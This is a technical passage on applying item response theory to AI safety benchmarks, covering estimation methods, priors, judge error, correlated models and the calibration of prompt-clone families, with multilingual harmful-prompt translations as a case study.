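Here m runs over the models, j runs over the items, and xₘⱼ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimates are the values of a and b that maximize L. A common program finds them by alternating two steps until the values settle. It uses the current item values to work out how plausible each ability is for each model, then refits every item's curve with those plausibilities as weights. It estimates the models' abilities last, with the item values held fixed. According to Chen and colleagues, this is the most widely used method of item calibration.

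A simpler method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates a single best ability for each model at the same time as the item values. Each added model adds another unknown, so the item estimates can stay biased however many models take the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a widely used knowledge test, rejects the method for that reason. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares the two methods on only nine models. They ranked the items almost identically in all four categories tested, including refusal of harmful requests, with rank correlations of at least 0.994. Their numerical scales differed, which hardly matters for ranking items but does matter to an evaluator who wants to reuse a difficulty value such as 1.5 from one study in another.

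Bayesian methods put a prior distribution on each unknown and combine it with the responses to get a posterior distribution. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) explains that sampling from the exact posterior is slow on large tables of responses. Many researchers therefore use variational inference, which searches for a simpler distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Spagliardi and colleagues did this with *py-irt* (2022), a Python library. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood and added priors for the item values.

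### Too few models for the number of items

For OR-Bench's hard subset, the 2PL has 2,636 item values to estimate from fewer than 200 rows of scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain two problems that result. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. In a small group of models, some items will split the models this way by chance. Difficulty estimates similarly become extreme when almost every model passes an item or almost every model fails it.

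A prior keeps difficulty estimates from growing without limit by penalizing extreme values. Spagliardi and colleagues gave each difficulty a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can gauge the strength of this prior by considering an item with a discrimination of 1 and 77 models whose known abilities follow a standard normal distribution.

| Models that fail the item | Estimated difficulty without a prior | Estimated difficulty with the prior |
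|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite value | −3.5 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −3.3 |
| 2 | −4.1 | −3.1 |

Without the prior, a single response moves the difficulty estimate by 0.7 logits. The prior makes the estimates steadier, but for very easy items they largely reflect the prior. A table of published difficulties would show −3.5 for a prompt that no model has ever failed, and a reader could easily mistake that value for a measurement.

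To test how reliable their discrimination estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models at random into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and checked how the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half did in the second. Without priors, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

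The remaining loss still matters because an item's peak information is proportional to the square of its discrimination. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has only 46% of its apparent peak information, so a standard error computed from the first fit would be too small by a factor of about 1.5. The loss comes from selecting items by their estimated discrimination. An evaluator who builds a short test from the items with the highest estimates will include those whose estimates are most inflated by chance.

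This check concerns discrimination. Difficulty tends to be easier to estimate, and the best evidence for that comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, difficulties estimated from two random groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992 across 14,042 items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses only 12 models, refits the difficulties 12 times with one model left out each time, and describes them as stable. But each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models, so its difficulties could hardly differ much from the original ones. Comparing difficulties fitted separately to two halves of six models each would be a far harder test.

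Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the problem by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They argue that standard IRT software was developed for human examinations, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers, far more items, and abilities that may be skewed or clustered. They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial responses under three item response models, and ran four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference, Markov chain Monte Carlo (a sampling method), and a neural network of the kind proposed in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They found that the classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones can give unreliable item values and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are far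 from normally distributed.

Safety data often have both problems. SafetyBench has 11,435 items but only 29 models, and 67 of 77 models cluster at the top of the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference to fit item response models to both datasets, so Jiang and colleagues' warning applies directly to their estimates for individual items, and less to conclusions that average over many items.

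### One, two, three or four parameters

Statistical tests rejected the 1PL's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks, but two common criteria give different results on whether the 2PL's extra parameters are justified. Both add a penalty for each parameter to the misfit, −2 log L, and the fit with the lower total is preferred. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the sample size, which here is the number of language models, so the penalty is about 5.1 per parameter for 170 models.

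The 2PL has the lower AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the 1PL has the lower BIC on seven. On SORRY-Bench, giving each of the 438 items its own discrimination reduces the misfit by about 4.5 per added parameter, which exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 but not BIC's penalty of 5.1. The reduction is only about 2.6 on the hard subset of OR-Bench. It is 5.7 on Health-ORSC, the one benchmark where the 2PL has both the lower AIC and the lower BIC.

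Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute BIC's preference for the simpler model to its heavy penalty on extra parameters, and cite the roughly tenfold spread in fitted discriminations as evidence for the 2PL. That argument is weaker than it looks, because their own split-half test shows that unregularized fits exaggerate the largest discriminations, and the unregularized 2PL also hit its iteration limit for most benchmarks. The results suggest that prompts do differ in discrimination, but that 170 models are too few to estimate each prompt's discrimination separately with any reliability. Priors are a sensible response because they pull the 2PL's estimates partway towards equal discriminations.

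Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected many more responses per prompt, with 1.9 million responses to 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Both AIC and BIC favoured the 2PL, and the misfit fell by about 96 per added parameter, although that figure counts repeated responses from closely related test-takers as separate evidence. Choosing the 2PL over the 1PL made little difference to the ranking of language models, and the abilities estimated under the two correlated at 0.977.

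The 3PL adds a floor, c, so that even a very unsafe model passes some of the time:

P(safe) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

In a multiple-choice exam, the floor c represents lucky guesses. Adding one to the 2PL improved AIC on only one safety benchmark, HarmBench, by 60 points, and BIC still favoured the 2PL there. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that HarmBench's judge may pass responses it should fail on some items. A floor would also change what b means. With c = 0.2 and a = 1, the chance of success reaches 50% about half a logit below b, so a 2PL that ignores the floor will tend to make the prompt look easier than it is.

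The 4PL also adds a ceiling, but it never had the lowest AIC. On several benchmarks its fitted likelihood was lower than the 3PL's. The optimization had failed in those cases, because the 4PL contains the 3PL as a special case and so its maximum likelihood cannot be lower. *Variational Item Response Theory* warns against using the 3PL on small or medium datasets.

### How well the responses locate the safest models

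Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between fitted abilities and raw safety scores on all six of their benchmarks. This suggests that the software works, but it is little evidence for the item response model, because when every language model answers the same items, a higher score nearly always means a higher ability. Their more interesting claim is that the 67 language models bunched near the top of the Anthropic Red Team benchmark have abilities spread over almost five logits, with a maximum of 6.06.

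Their method allows a rough check of the top figure. It gives each ability a standard normal prior, and the estimate is the value of θ that satisfies

Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = θ.

The left side is the number of successes beyond what the fit predicts, weighted by discrimination, and the right side is the pull of the prior towards zero. At θ = 6.06, the two sides balance only if the language model did much better than predicted. If every discrimination were 1 and the model failed one of 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.999, the fit would predict about seven failures. Without the prior, the estimate would rise to about 8, where the fit predicts one failure, so in this simplified case the prior alone lowers the safest model's estimated ability by about two logits.

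For a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Those rates are more than five logits apart, which is about as wide as the whole spread among the 67 models. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error but report no standard errors for these abilities. With every discrimination set to 1, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.35 for the top model, but it counts the prior as data and treats all the item parameters as exactly known.

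*Position* (2025) notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if the items they fail differ in discrimination. Two models that each failed one prompt in 1,000 may therefore get different estimates only because those two prompts have different estimated discriminations. Without a prior, a model that passed every prompt has no finite ability estimate. To separate such models reliably, an evaluator needs prompts that they fail fairly often, which is a good reason to generate harder variants.

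### Checking the fit on held-out models

Spagliardi and colleagues compared each item's predicted pass rate with its observed one and found typical errors of 0.008 to 0.038, depending on the benchmark. They note that this check uses the same data as the fit. A stricter check is to calibrate the items on some of the models and test whether the item values work for the others.

Adaptive testing checks whether the fitted values carry over to new models, because a short test chosen by those values works only if they do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on 75% of their models and tested the other 25%, over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, about ten adaptively chosen items, 1% to 3% of the full benchmark, estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the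 eight benchmarks. On five of their six benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues needed at most a fifth of the items to rank ten held-out models with a correlation of 0.90 to the full ranking, though random items did equally well on HarmBench. The exception was SafetyBench, where more than 3,000 adaptively chosen items reached a correlation of only 0.82, while the same fitted values applied to random items reached 0.97. Adaptive selection probably did worse there because only 19 models were left for calibrating 11,435 items, and the program kept choosing items whose high discrimination estimates were due to chance.

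These results support the item values as a set, for models drawn at random from the same pool. They don't show that the difficulty estimate for any single prompt is accurate, because errors on individual prompts largely cancel in a total score.

### Sampling each prompt more than once

At ordinary sampling temperatures, a language model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next, so a table with one response per prompt contains noise that hides much of the underlying pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by simulating scores from a single known trait and computing how much of the table's variance the first principal component, the strongest common pattern, could recover. It recovered 24% with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. They used ten in their own study. A weak first component in single-response data is therefore poor evidence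 that several traits affect the responses.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided most of this noise by setting the temperature to zero, but that changes what the score measures. A model that would refuse a prompt on 60% of attempts may be recorded as a success, and one that would refuse on 40% as a failure. This rounding can make items look more discriminating than they would be in ordinary use, and it hides rare failures almost entirely. An item's description should include the temperature and number of samples as well as the scoring rule.

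Repeated responses can't replace additional models. Models of equal ability still differ in how they treat a particular prompt, and asking the same model again leaves that difference in place. Let v be the variance of those true success rates around their mean p. If N models each give R responses, the variance of the observed average is

[v + (p(1 − p) − v) / R] / N.

If p = 0.5 and models' success rates typically differ from it by 0.3, v is 0.09. Collecting ten responses per model is then about as informative as collecting one response each from 2.4 times as many models. Collecting more responses per model can raise this figure to at most 2.8.

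Some tests offer something better than repeated sampling. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can often read off the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit a single 2PL to such probabilities and to ordinary right-or-wrong scores. For a recorded value q between 0 and 1, their method maximizes the sum of

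q · log P + (1 − q) · log(1 − P)

over all models and items. If q is 1 or 0, this is the usual likelihood. A probability of 0.7 contributes as 70% of a success and 30% of a failure, with less noise than a single draw.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with binary scores gave slightly more accurate item values than adding 100 more models with binary scores. But when they started with 100 models with probabilities and added some with binary scores, the item values at first became less accurate, because the method gives noisy and precise records equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the simulations used an assumed noise level rather than a measured one. With either type of score, the error in item values fell with the square root of the number of models.

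The method assumes that binary and probability records have the same expected value. Takayama and Shimizu tested this on 22 models with both kinds of record for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The binary records, made at temperature zero, tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities. Converting each probability into a right-or-wrong score for the most likely option removed much of the gap. Nobody has yet applied the method to safety prompts. Responses to these are free text, so there is no single option whose probability could be used. The nearest equivalent is the share of sampled responses that a judge passes.

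### Judge error as part of the item

A judge makes two kinds of error. Let s be the chance that it passes a response that really is safe, and f the chance that it passes one that isn't. If the true probability of a safe response is P, the probability of a response scored as safe is

f + (s − f)P.

The judge therefore gives the item a floor at f and a ceiling at s, the two parameters that the 4PL adds. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the judge's errors move the 50% point by only about 0.1 logits when a = 1, but they distort the top of the curve severely. A model that responds safely 99.9% of the time gets a score near 95%, so its log-odds fall from 6.9 to 2.9.

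Error rates of that size are realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published judging methods on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. The best method agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses in one set and 95% in the other. A weaker method was 85.5% accurate on the second set, which excluded plain refusals, but about 35% of the responses it flagged as successful attacks were unsuccessful according to the human labels. Partial or evasive answers are evidently harder to judge than refusals. Perturbed prompts probably draw more of these answers, so a judge that is accurate on plain prompts may be less accurate on their clones.

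Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that judges err at different rates for different models. If the rates were equal, the error would mainly blur the scale. Their main judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 responses. The team also had other judges score 9,450 further responses from three models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share scored as unsafe from 2.8% to 3.6% for a DeepSeek model (about 0.2 logits), from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini (about 0.4), and from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model (about 0.2). With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the share rose for GPT-4o mini and fell for the other two, so no single correction for strictness would make these judges agree.

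The judge also affects how repeatable a score is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same models twice, so any difference in scores was noise unless a provider had changed the model in between. On Do-Not-Answer, which uses a classifier as the judge, the typical model's scores differed between runs on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a cut-off to a similarity score, they differed on 25%, because a small change in wording can move a response across the cut-off.

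The judge's errors do the most harm to a difficulty scale when they recur on the same prompt. If the judge regularly flags a harmless story by mistake, the prompt gets too high a difficulty, and adding models or samples only makes the wrong value more precise. An evaluator can look for such prompts by storing the responses, having a second judge score them, and refitting the model. A person needs to read any prompt whose difficulty changes by more than the stated error before it is used as an anchor.

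### Models that share a developer or a base model

The formulas for standard errors assume that language models are drawn independently from some population. Of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen series, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI. Several models from other companies are modified versions of Meta's Llama, and two entries in the catalogue appear to be the same model under different names. Models with a common origin are likely to share training data and therefore quirks, such as refusing anything that mentions a particular drug. If 36 models share a quirk, the fit still treats their responses as 36 independent pieces of evidence about a prompt.

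The 61 "model configurations" in Zhang and colleagues' study are 16 models at up to four sampling settings each. Two settings of one model differed in ability by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for pairs of different models with similar overall failure rates, so the additional settings are close to repeated samples. If they add no information, a standard error based on 61 test-takers is about half as large as it should be. Zhang and colleagues refitted with one setting per model and got nearly the same ranking, so the duplicates did not distort it. But 16 models is still a small sample for estimating difficulty.

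Public leaderboards are even more repetitive. The population of about 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* contains only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper treats this repetition as harmless for item values estimated from so many models. That is probably right for precision within that population, and the correlation of 0.992 between random halves supports it. But both halves contain the same families, so the correlation doesn't show how well the item values would hold for a new family.

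Zhang and colleagues measured how often predictions ranked a safe response above an unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they held out 20% of the data at random, their item response model scored 0.94 and the best simple average scored 0.89. When they held out a whole family, meaning all the models from one developer, the item response model scored 0.83, lower than the 0.86 they got by using each prompt's average pass rate in each language.

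An evaluator who reports the error of a difficulty estimate should therefore recalculate it without each developer's models in turn and measure how much it changes. This will usually give a larger and more realistic estimate of the error than the software's own. The choice of developers also limits what the scale covers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' newest Anthropic models are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of their OpenAI models are small or older. They say that future models will need their own calibration, and a prompt that all 192 of these models handle safely might still distinguish between later models.

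## Modelling families of prompts that share a parent

If an evaluator has calibrated nineteen clones of a prompt, their difficulties should be good evidence about the difficulty of a twentieth. An ordinary 2PL fit does not use that evidence, because it estimates each prompt's difficulty as if the prompts were unrelated. Psychometricians have tried to use it by predicting difficulty from a prompt's features and by estimating how widely difficulties vary within a family.

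### Difficulty as a sum of feature effects

In 1973, Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch curve but replaces each item's separate difficulty with a sum:

b_j = Σ_k q_jk · η_k.

Here q_jk indicates whether (or how many times) item j has feature k, and η_k is the number of logits the feature adds to the difficulty. Suppose the shed prompt has a difficulty of −2, translation into French adds 0.4, and dropping the claim of ownership adds 1.2. A French clone without the claim then has a difficulty of −2 + 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.4. A thousand clones built from a dozen features would need only a dozen estimates, and every response to a French clone would help estimate the French effect.

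The weakness of the model is that two clones with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls this rather unrealistic, because features almost never explain difficulty perfectly. It is certainly unrealistic for safety prompts, given the effects of paraphrase that Anonto and colleagues found. De Boeck's remedy is an error term, as in ordinary regression:

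b_j = Σ_k q_jk · η_k + ε_j, with ε_j normally distributed.

Without the error term, an evaluator will also be far too confident about the feature effects. Suppose an evaluator compares ten French prompts with ten unrelated English ones, and the difficulties of prompts with the same features have a standard deviation of 1 logit. The standard error of the French effect can't fall below √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45 logits, however many language models take the test, because twenty prompts are a small sample. But under Fischer's original model, the standard error would shrink towards zero as the evaluator added language models. Psycholinguists made the same mistake with samples of words, and since Clark's 1973 paper they have called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

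Once the model has an error term, a list of features describes a population of possible prompts. Generating a clone amounts to drawing one prompt from that population.

### A distribution of difficulty for each family

Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, built a model around this idea. Each family has its own distribution of item parameters, and each clone's parameters are a draw from it. If only difficulty varies, the model for clone j in family f is

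b_jf ~ N(μ_f, τ_f²),

where μ_f is the family's mean difficulty and τ_f is its within-family spread, measured as a standard deviation. The full version lets discrimination and the guessing floor vary as well.

Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, combined this with Fischer's model by making the family mean μ_f a sum of feature effects. Radicals then determine the mean, and incidentals produce the spread around it.

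The family distribution helps most with a clone that has few responses. Suppose a clone's own responses give a difficulty estimate b̂ with standard error s. The best combined estimate is approximately

w · b̂ + (1 − w) · μ_f, where w = τ_f² / (τ_f² + s²).

Suppose a clone has b̂ = 2 and s = 0.5, and its family mean is 0. If τ_f is 0.5, the combined estimate is 1.0, halfway between b̂ and the family mean. If τ_f is 1.5, siblings predict the clone's difficulty much less well, and the combined estimate is 1.8. Like a general-purpose prior, the family distribution gives a finite difficulty to a clone that every language model passes, but it pulls the estimate towards the clone's siblings instead of towards the average of all prompts.

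Geerlings and colleagues tried their model on picture analogies from an intelligence test that 1,350 children had taken. The test's designers had written three items at each of 11 difficulty levels, and the analysis treated each level as a family. When each family had its own mean, family membership explained about 90% of the variance in item difficulty. The within-family spread was 0.35, on a scale where the children's abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

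Geerlings and colleagues then tested whether two of the designers' rules, the number of geometric elements in a picture and the number of transformations applied to them, could replace the separate means. Increasing either number clearly made items harder, but together the two rules explained only 78% of the variance, and the within-family spread rose to 0.53. Four families had the same values on both rules, yet their mean difficulties ranged from −2.1 to −0.9. They rejected the two-rule version. Although the test was written to a theory of difficulty, the two rules did not account for differences of more than one standard deviation of ability.

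### The family response curve

An evaluator can work out a language model's chance of passing an uncalibrated clone by averaging over the difficulties the clone might have. Charles Lewis introduced such averages in 1985 as expected response functions. *Dealing with Uncertainty about Item Parameters* (Mislevy, Wingersky and Sheehan, 1994) developed them for items with imprecise calibrations. *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration* (Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson, 2003) applied them to clones and called the result the family expected response function.

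The average has an exact formula if the curve is a normal ogive, Φ(a(θ − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below x. Write the clone's difficulty as μ + τ_f·E, where E is another standard normal variable, independent of Z. The clone is passed when

Z < a(θ − μ − τ_f·E), or equivalently Z + aτ_f·E < a(θ − μ).

The left side of the second inequality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + a²τ_f². The probability of success is therefore Φ(a(θ − μ) / √(1 + a²τ_f²)), which is the same curve with a gentler slope. Mislevy and colleagues write the new slope as (a⁻² + τ_f²)^(−1/2).

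The logistic curve has no such exact result, but σ(z) is very close to Φ(z/1.7). Dividing a by 1.7 on the way in and multiplying by it on the way out gives

P(safe) ≈ σ(a(θ − μ) / √(1 + a²τ_f²/2.89)),

since 1.7² = 2.89. For prompts with a = 1, the formula gives these values.

| Within-family spread τ_f | Slope left | Pass rate two logits above the family mean | Uncalibrated clones worth 100 calibrated ones |
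|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 88% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 87% | 104 |
| 1 | 86% | 85% | 116 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 82% | 133 |
| 2 | 65% | 79% | 154 |

The last column is for a language model whose ability equals the family mean. Let s be the share of slope left. Each clone's own curve has slope aP(1 − P), and the average of these slopes is the slope of the family curve at its centre, as/4. P(1 − P) therefore averages s/4 over the clones, and a clone of known difficulty gives a²s/4 units of information on average. An uncalibrated clone gives (as)²/4, which is s times as much. With a spread of 1.5, the evaluator needs about a third more clones to reach the same precision if they are uncalibrated, and a program can write the extra clones for almost nothing.

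Items with higher discrimination lose a larger share of their slope, because the loss depends on the product of a and τ_f. With a = 2 and a spread of 1.5, only 49% of the slope is left. For the picture analogies, where items had an average discrimination of 0.88 in normal-ogive units, the spread of 0.35 leaves about 96%.

The family curve is also only an average. With a = 1 and a spread of 1.5, a language model two logits above the family mean passes 82% of clones overall, but its chance of passing is 62% on a clone one standard deviation harder than average and 97% on a clone one standard deviation easier. Evaluators still have to test a particular prompt to find out how hard it is.

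### When a clone needs no calibration of its own

Geerlings and colleagues note that, in principle, new clones need no calibration once earlier clones have given a precise enough estimate of the family's distribution. *Optimal test design with rule-based item generation* covers tests assembled from individually calibrated items, tests generated on the fly from calibrated families, and tests generated directly from calibrated features, without calibrating even the family.

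Individual calibration adds more when the family's spread is larger. Under the best conditions, testing a clone on 16 language models gives an estimate of its difficulty with a standard error of 0.5 when a = 1. If the family's spread is 0.5, combining that estimate with the family distribution reduces the uncertainty to 0.35 and raises the slope from 96% to 98%, which hardly justifies the extra testing. If the spread is 1.5, the same test reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 and raises the slope from 75% to 96%.

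The family mean needs more care, because any error in it affects every clone drawn from the family and generating more clones won't average it out. If ten calibrated clones each have a standard error of 0.5, the family mean has a standard error of about 0.22 when the spread within the family is 0.5, and 0.50 when the spread is 1.5. With the larger spread, it takes 50 calibrated clones to bring the standard error back to 0.22. The spread is even harder to estimate. Three clones give a standard deviation that is uncertain by about half its value, and 20 clones reduce that to about 16%. With only three items per family, Geerlings and colleagues assumed the same spread for all 11 families.

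They also simulated how best to divide up a fixed number of test-takers, each of whom answered one item from every family. Using 20 clones per family instead of 10 halved the number of people who answered each clone, so estimates for individual clones got worse. But estimates of the family's mean difficulty improved in three of the four designs. With eight families and 500 test-takers, for example, the average error fell from 0.114 to 0.103. In the fourth design, with 16 families and 1,000 test-takers, these estimates got slightly worse.

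Language models, unlike schoolchildren, can answer every clone, but each response costs money. To estimate the family mean, it is better to collect one response from each language model to each of ten clones than ten responses from each model to a single clone. Both plans cost the same and average out the randomness of sampling, but only the first also averages out the differences between clones.

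New clones should also come from the same generator, with the same instructions and screening, as the ones the evaluator calibrated, or they will be draws from a different distribution. The family curve applies to one response per clone from each language model. If a language model answers the same clone ten times, all ten responses depend on that clone's particular difficulty, and multiplying ten family-curve probabilities would treat them as responses to ten separately drawn clones. *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions* (2003), by Sinharay and colleagues, makes the related point that calibration must also allow for dependence between items from one family.

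### 315 prompts and their translations

Zhang and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind of decomposition on safety prompts. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. Each English prompt is in effect a parent with nine clones. All 61 model configurations answered every version ten times, producing the 1.9 million responses.

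Their equation, in the notation used here, is

P(safe) = σ(a_j[(θ_m + δ_mL) − (β_j + γ_L + τ_jL)]).

β_j is the difficulty of prompt j in English, γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt, and τ_jL is the further shift in difficulty for prompt j in language L. δ_mL adjusts the ability of language model m, which may be more or less safe in language L than in English. All three language terms are zero for English. The shift τ_jL applies to a single clone, so it corresponds to the error ε in De Boeck's equation, not the standard deviation τ_f.

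The data alone can't separate γ_L from a shift common to all the τ values in that language. Zhang and colleagues address this partly by holding the shifts of 40 anchor prompts close to zero. They also use a horseshoe prior, which pulls most shifts strongly towards zero but lets a few be large. Discrimination, a_j, is the same in every language, so the model can't represent a translation that separates safe from unsafe language models less sharply than the original.

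The shifts were considerable, with a median size of 0.46. The average discrimination was 2.72, so a typical shift changes the log-odds of a safe response by about 1.25, enough to take a pass rate of 90% down to 72% or up to 97%. If the shifts followed a normal distribution with that median, the family curve would keep about 68% of its slope. The real distribution has a longer tail, so the loss of slope is probably greater.

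Zhang and colleagues' most important result for anyone who generates clones is that language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in these shifts, τ. Knowing that a clone is a Swahili version of a prompt about weapons, for example, reduces the spread of its possible shifts by only about 4%. The 8.2% excludes the average effect of each language, which γ_L has already absorbed. Adding that average effect to the parent's difficulty therefore still leaves most of the clone-by-clone variation in place.

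Noise in the responses accounts for little of the remaining 92%. Estimates of τ from separate sets of repeated responses correlated at 0.89 on average. The shifts also partly carry over to other developers' models. When Zhang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, including τ raised the accuracy of their predictions for that developer's models from 0.807 to 0.834, where 0.5 is chance.

The parent carries some information about the shifts. The strongest common pattern among them affected all nine languages about equally, so if one translation is harder than expected, the others tend to be too. This may be partly because the shifts are measured from English, so an unusually easy English wording makes all nine translations seem unusually hard. A hierarchical cloning model avoids this by treating the parent as another member of the family, with its own deviation from the mean. Either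 way, an evaluator who calibrates two or three translations of a prompt should learn something about the rest.

### Mistranslations and other large shifts

Seven of the 15 largest shifts come from one request about starting a car without its key. They range from 5.0 in Italian to 8.6 in Swahili. A native speaker found that the Bengali version, with a shift of 8.2, asks how to warm up a car. In other prompts, the Bengali version changed illegal drugs to medicines, and both the Bengali and Chinese versions changed a question about spiking a drink to one about drinking someone else's.

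Such errors seem to make a prompt harder, although one would expect a prompt that no longer asks for anything very harmful to be easier. The scoring rule may explain this. Both of the judge's safe scores describe responses that refuse the harmful request. A helpful answer to an accidentally harmless question fits neither description, so the judge may well mark it as unsafe. The original prompts raise the same problem, because GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or open to a benign reading.

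Mistranslation can't fully explain the car request, however. Its Thai version had a shift of 7.9 but isn't among the translations that native speakers rated poor. English slang for the act may trigger refusals that a plainer description in another language does not, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that large shifts cluster in physical categories such as theft and weapons, but the evidence about theft comes largely from one parent, the same car request. Among the 100 largest positive shifts, theft has the highest average of any harm category, at 4.0 over 18 cases. Without the seven versions of the car request, that average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the averages for bullying and discrimination. The average for weapons is still fairly high, at 2.7.

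Across the whole set, translation quality was only weakly related to the shifts. Native speakers rated all 945 Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. The average shift was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones, but the rank correlation between rating and shift was −0.01. For automatic quality scores, the correlation reached about −0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variance. The correlations can be this small despite the large difference in averages because so few translations were poor.

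Checking translations would therefore remove some outliers but leave most of the variation. Of the 50 most extreme shifts among the rated translations, six came from severe mistranslations, three times as many as chance would produce. Thirty came from translations with a perfect rating. For 12 of those 30, native speakers saw a cultural or conceptual gap, such as a reference to an American agency or identity number, or wording that sounded less threatening in their language. These differences could plausibly explain the shifts, but the speakers knew they were looking for an explanation, and there was no comparison group of translations with perfect ratings and small shifts.

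### Predicting responses in a new language

Zhang and colleagues also left out one language at a time and predicted its responses from the other nine. On the same measure of accuracy, these predictions averaged 0.875, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages. Predictions based only on each language model's overall pass rate scored 0.701.

This is good evidence that β and θ carry over between languages, but it is less helpful for clones. The score is 0.875 with or without τ, because the shifts for an untested language are unknown. When the missing responses were scattered at random across all ten languages, so that the other responses could reveal each shift, including τ raised the score from 0.887 to 0.939. The score also depends only on ranking within a language, so it would not change if every prompt in the new language were two logits harder than predicted. An evaluator could therefore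 predict fairly well which prompts will cause trouble in a new language and still be badly wrong about how often they will.

The comparison also omits an obvious simple predictor, a prompt's average pass rate across the other languages. This average might account for much of the 0.875, since a prompt that is hard in nine languages is likely to be hard in a tenth.

### The same approach on a knowledge test

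*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* applies Fischer's model with an error term to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. It first estimates each question's difficulty from the responses of 1,000 language models, then regresses those difficulties on nine features computed from the text, including the depth of reasoning required, the rarity of the words and the density of named entities. The nine features explain 3.57% of the variance in difficulty, so accounting for them reduces the standard deviation only from 2.24 to about 2.20.

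Better features might help, but probably not by much. A regression on a sentence encoder's embedding of the whole question, including the answer options, explained 12.7% of the variance on held-out questions. The question's subject alone explained 13.5%, and the two together explained 16.0%.

| Items | Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 33 picture analogies | Family | 90% of difficulty |
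| 33 picture analogies | Two design rules | 78% of difficulty |
| 14,042 MMLU questions | Subject | 14% of difficulty |
| 14,042 MMLU questions | Nine text features | 4% of difficulty |
| Translations of safety prompts | Language and harm category | 8% of τ |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. The one for safety prompts covers only the difficulty left after subtracting the prompt's English hardness and the average effect of the language, so it would be higher for difficulty as a whole. The figures for analogies are inflated, since 11 family means would explain roughly 30% of the variance among 33 unrelated items by chance. Still, the contrast is too large to be an artefact. The designers wrote the analogies to vary in a few known ways, whereas MMLU's questions come from 57 subjects and nobody designed them around the nine features. Safety clones have known parents and known perturbations,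 as the analogies do, but as with MMLU, no one has a good theory of what makes them difficult.

The MMLU analysis also gives a reason to doubt the assumption in Fischer's model that a feature has the same effect everywhere. Named entities made questions harder in science and mathematics but had almost no effect in other subjects. This was the only one of nine such differences to pass the strictest statistical test, so the evidence for varying effects is modest. A safety evaluator should still check whether slang, for instance, adds the same difficulty to a prompt about drugs as to one about fraud before using a single value for both.

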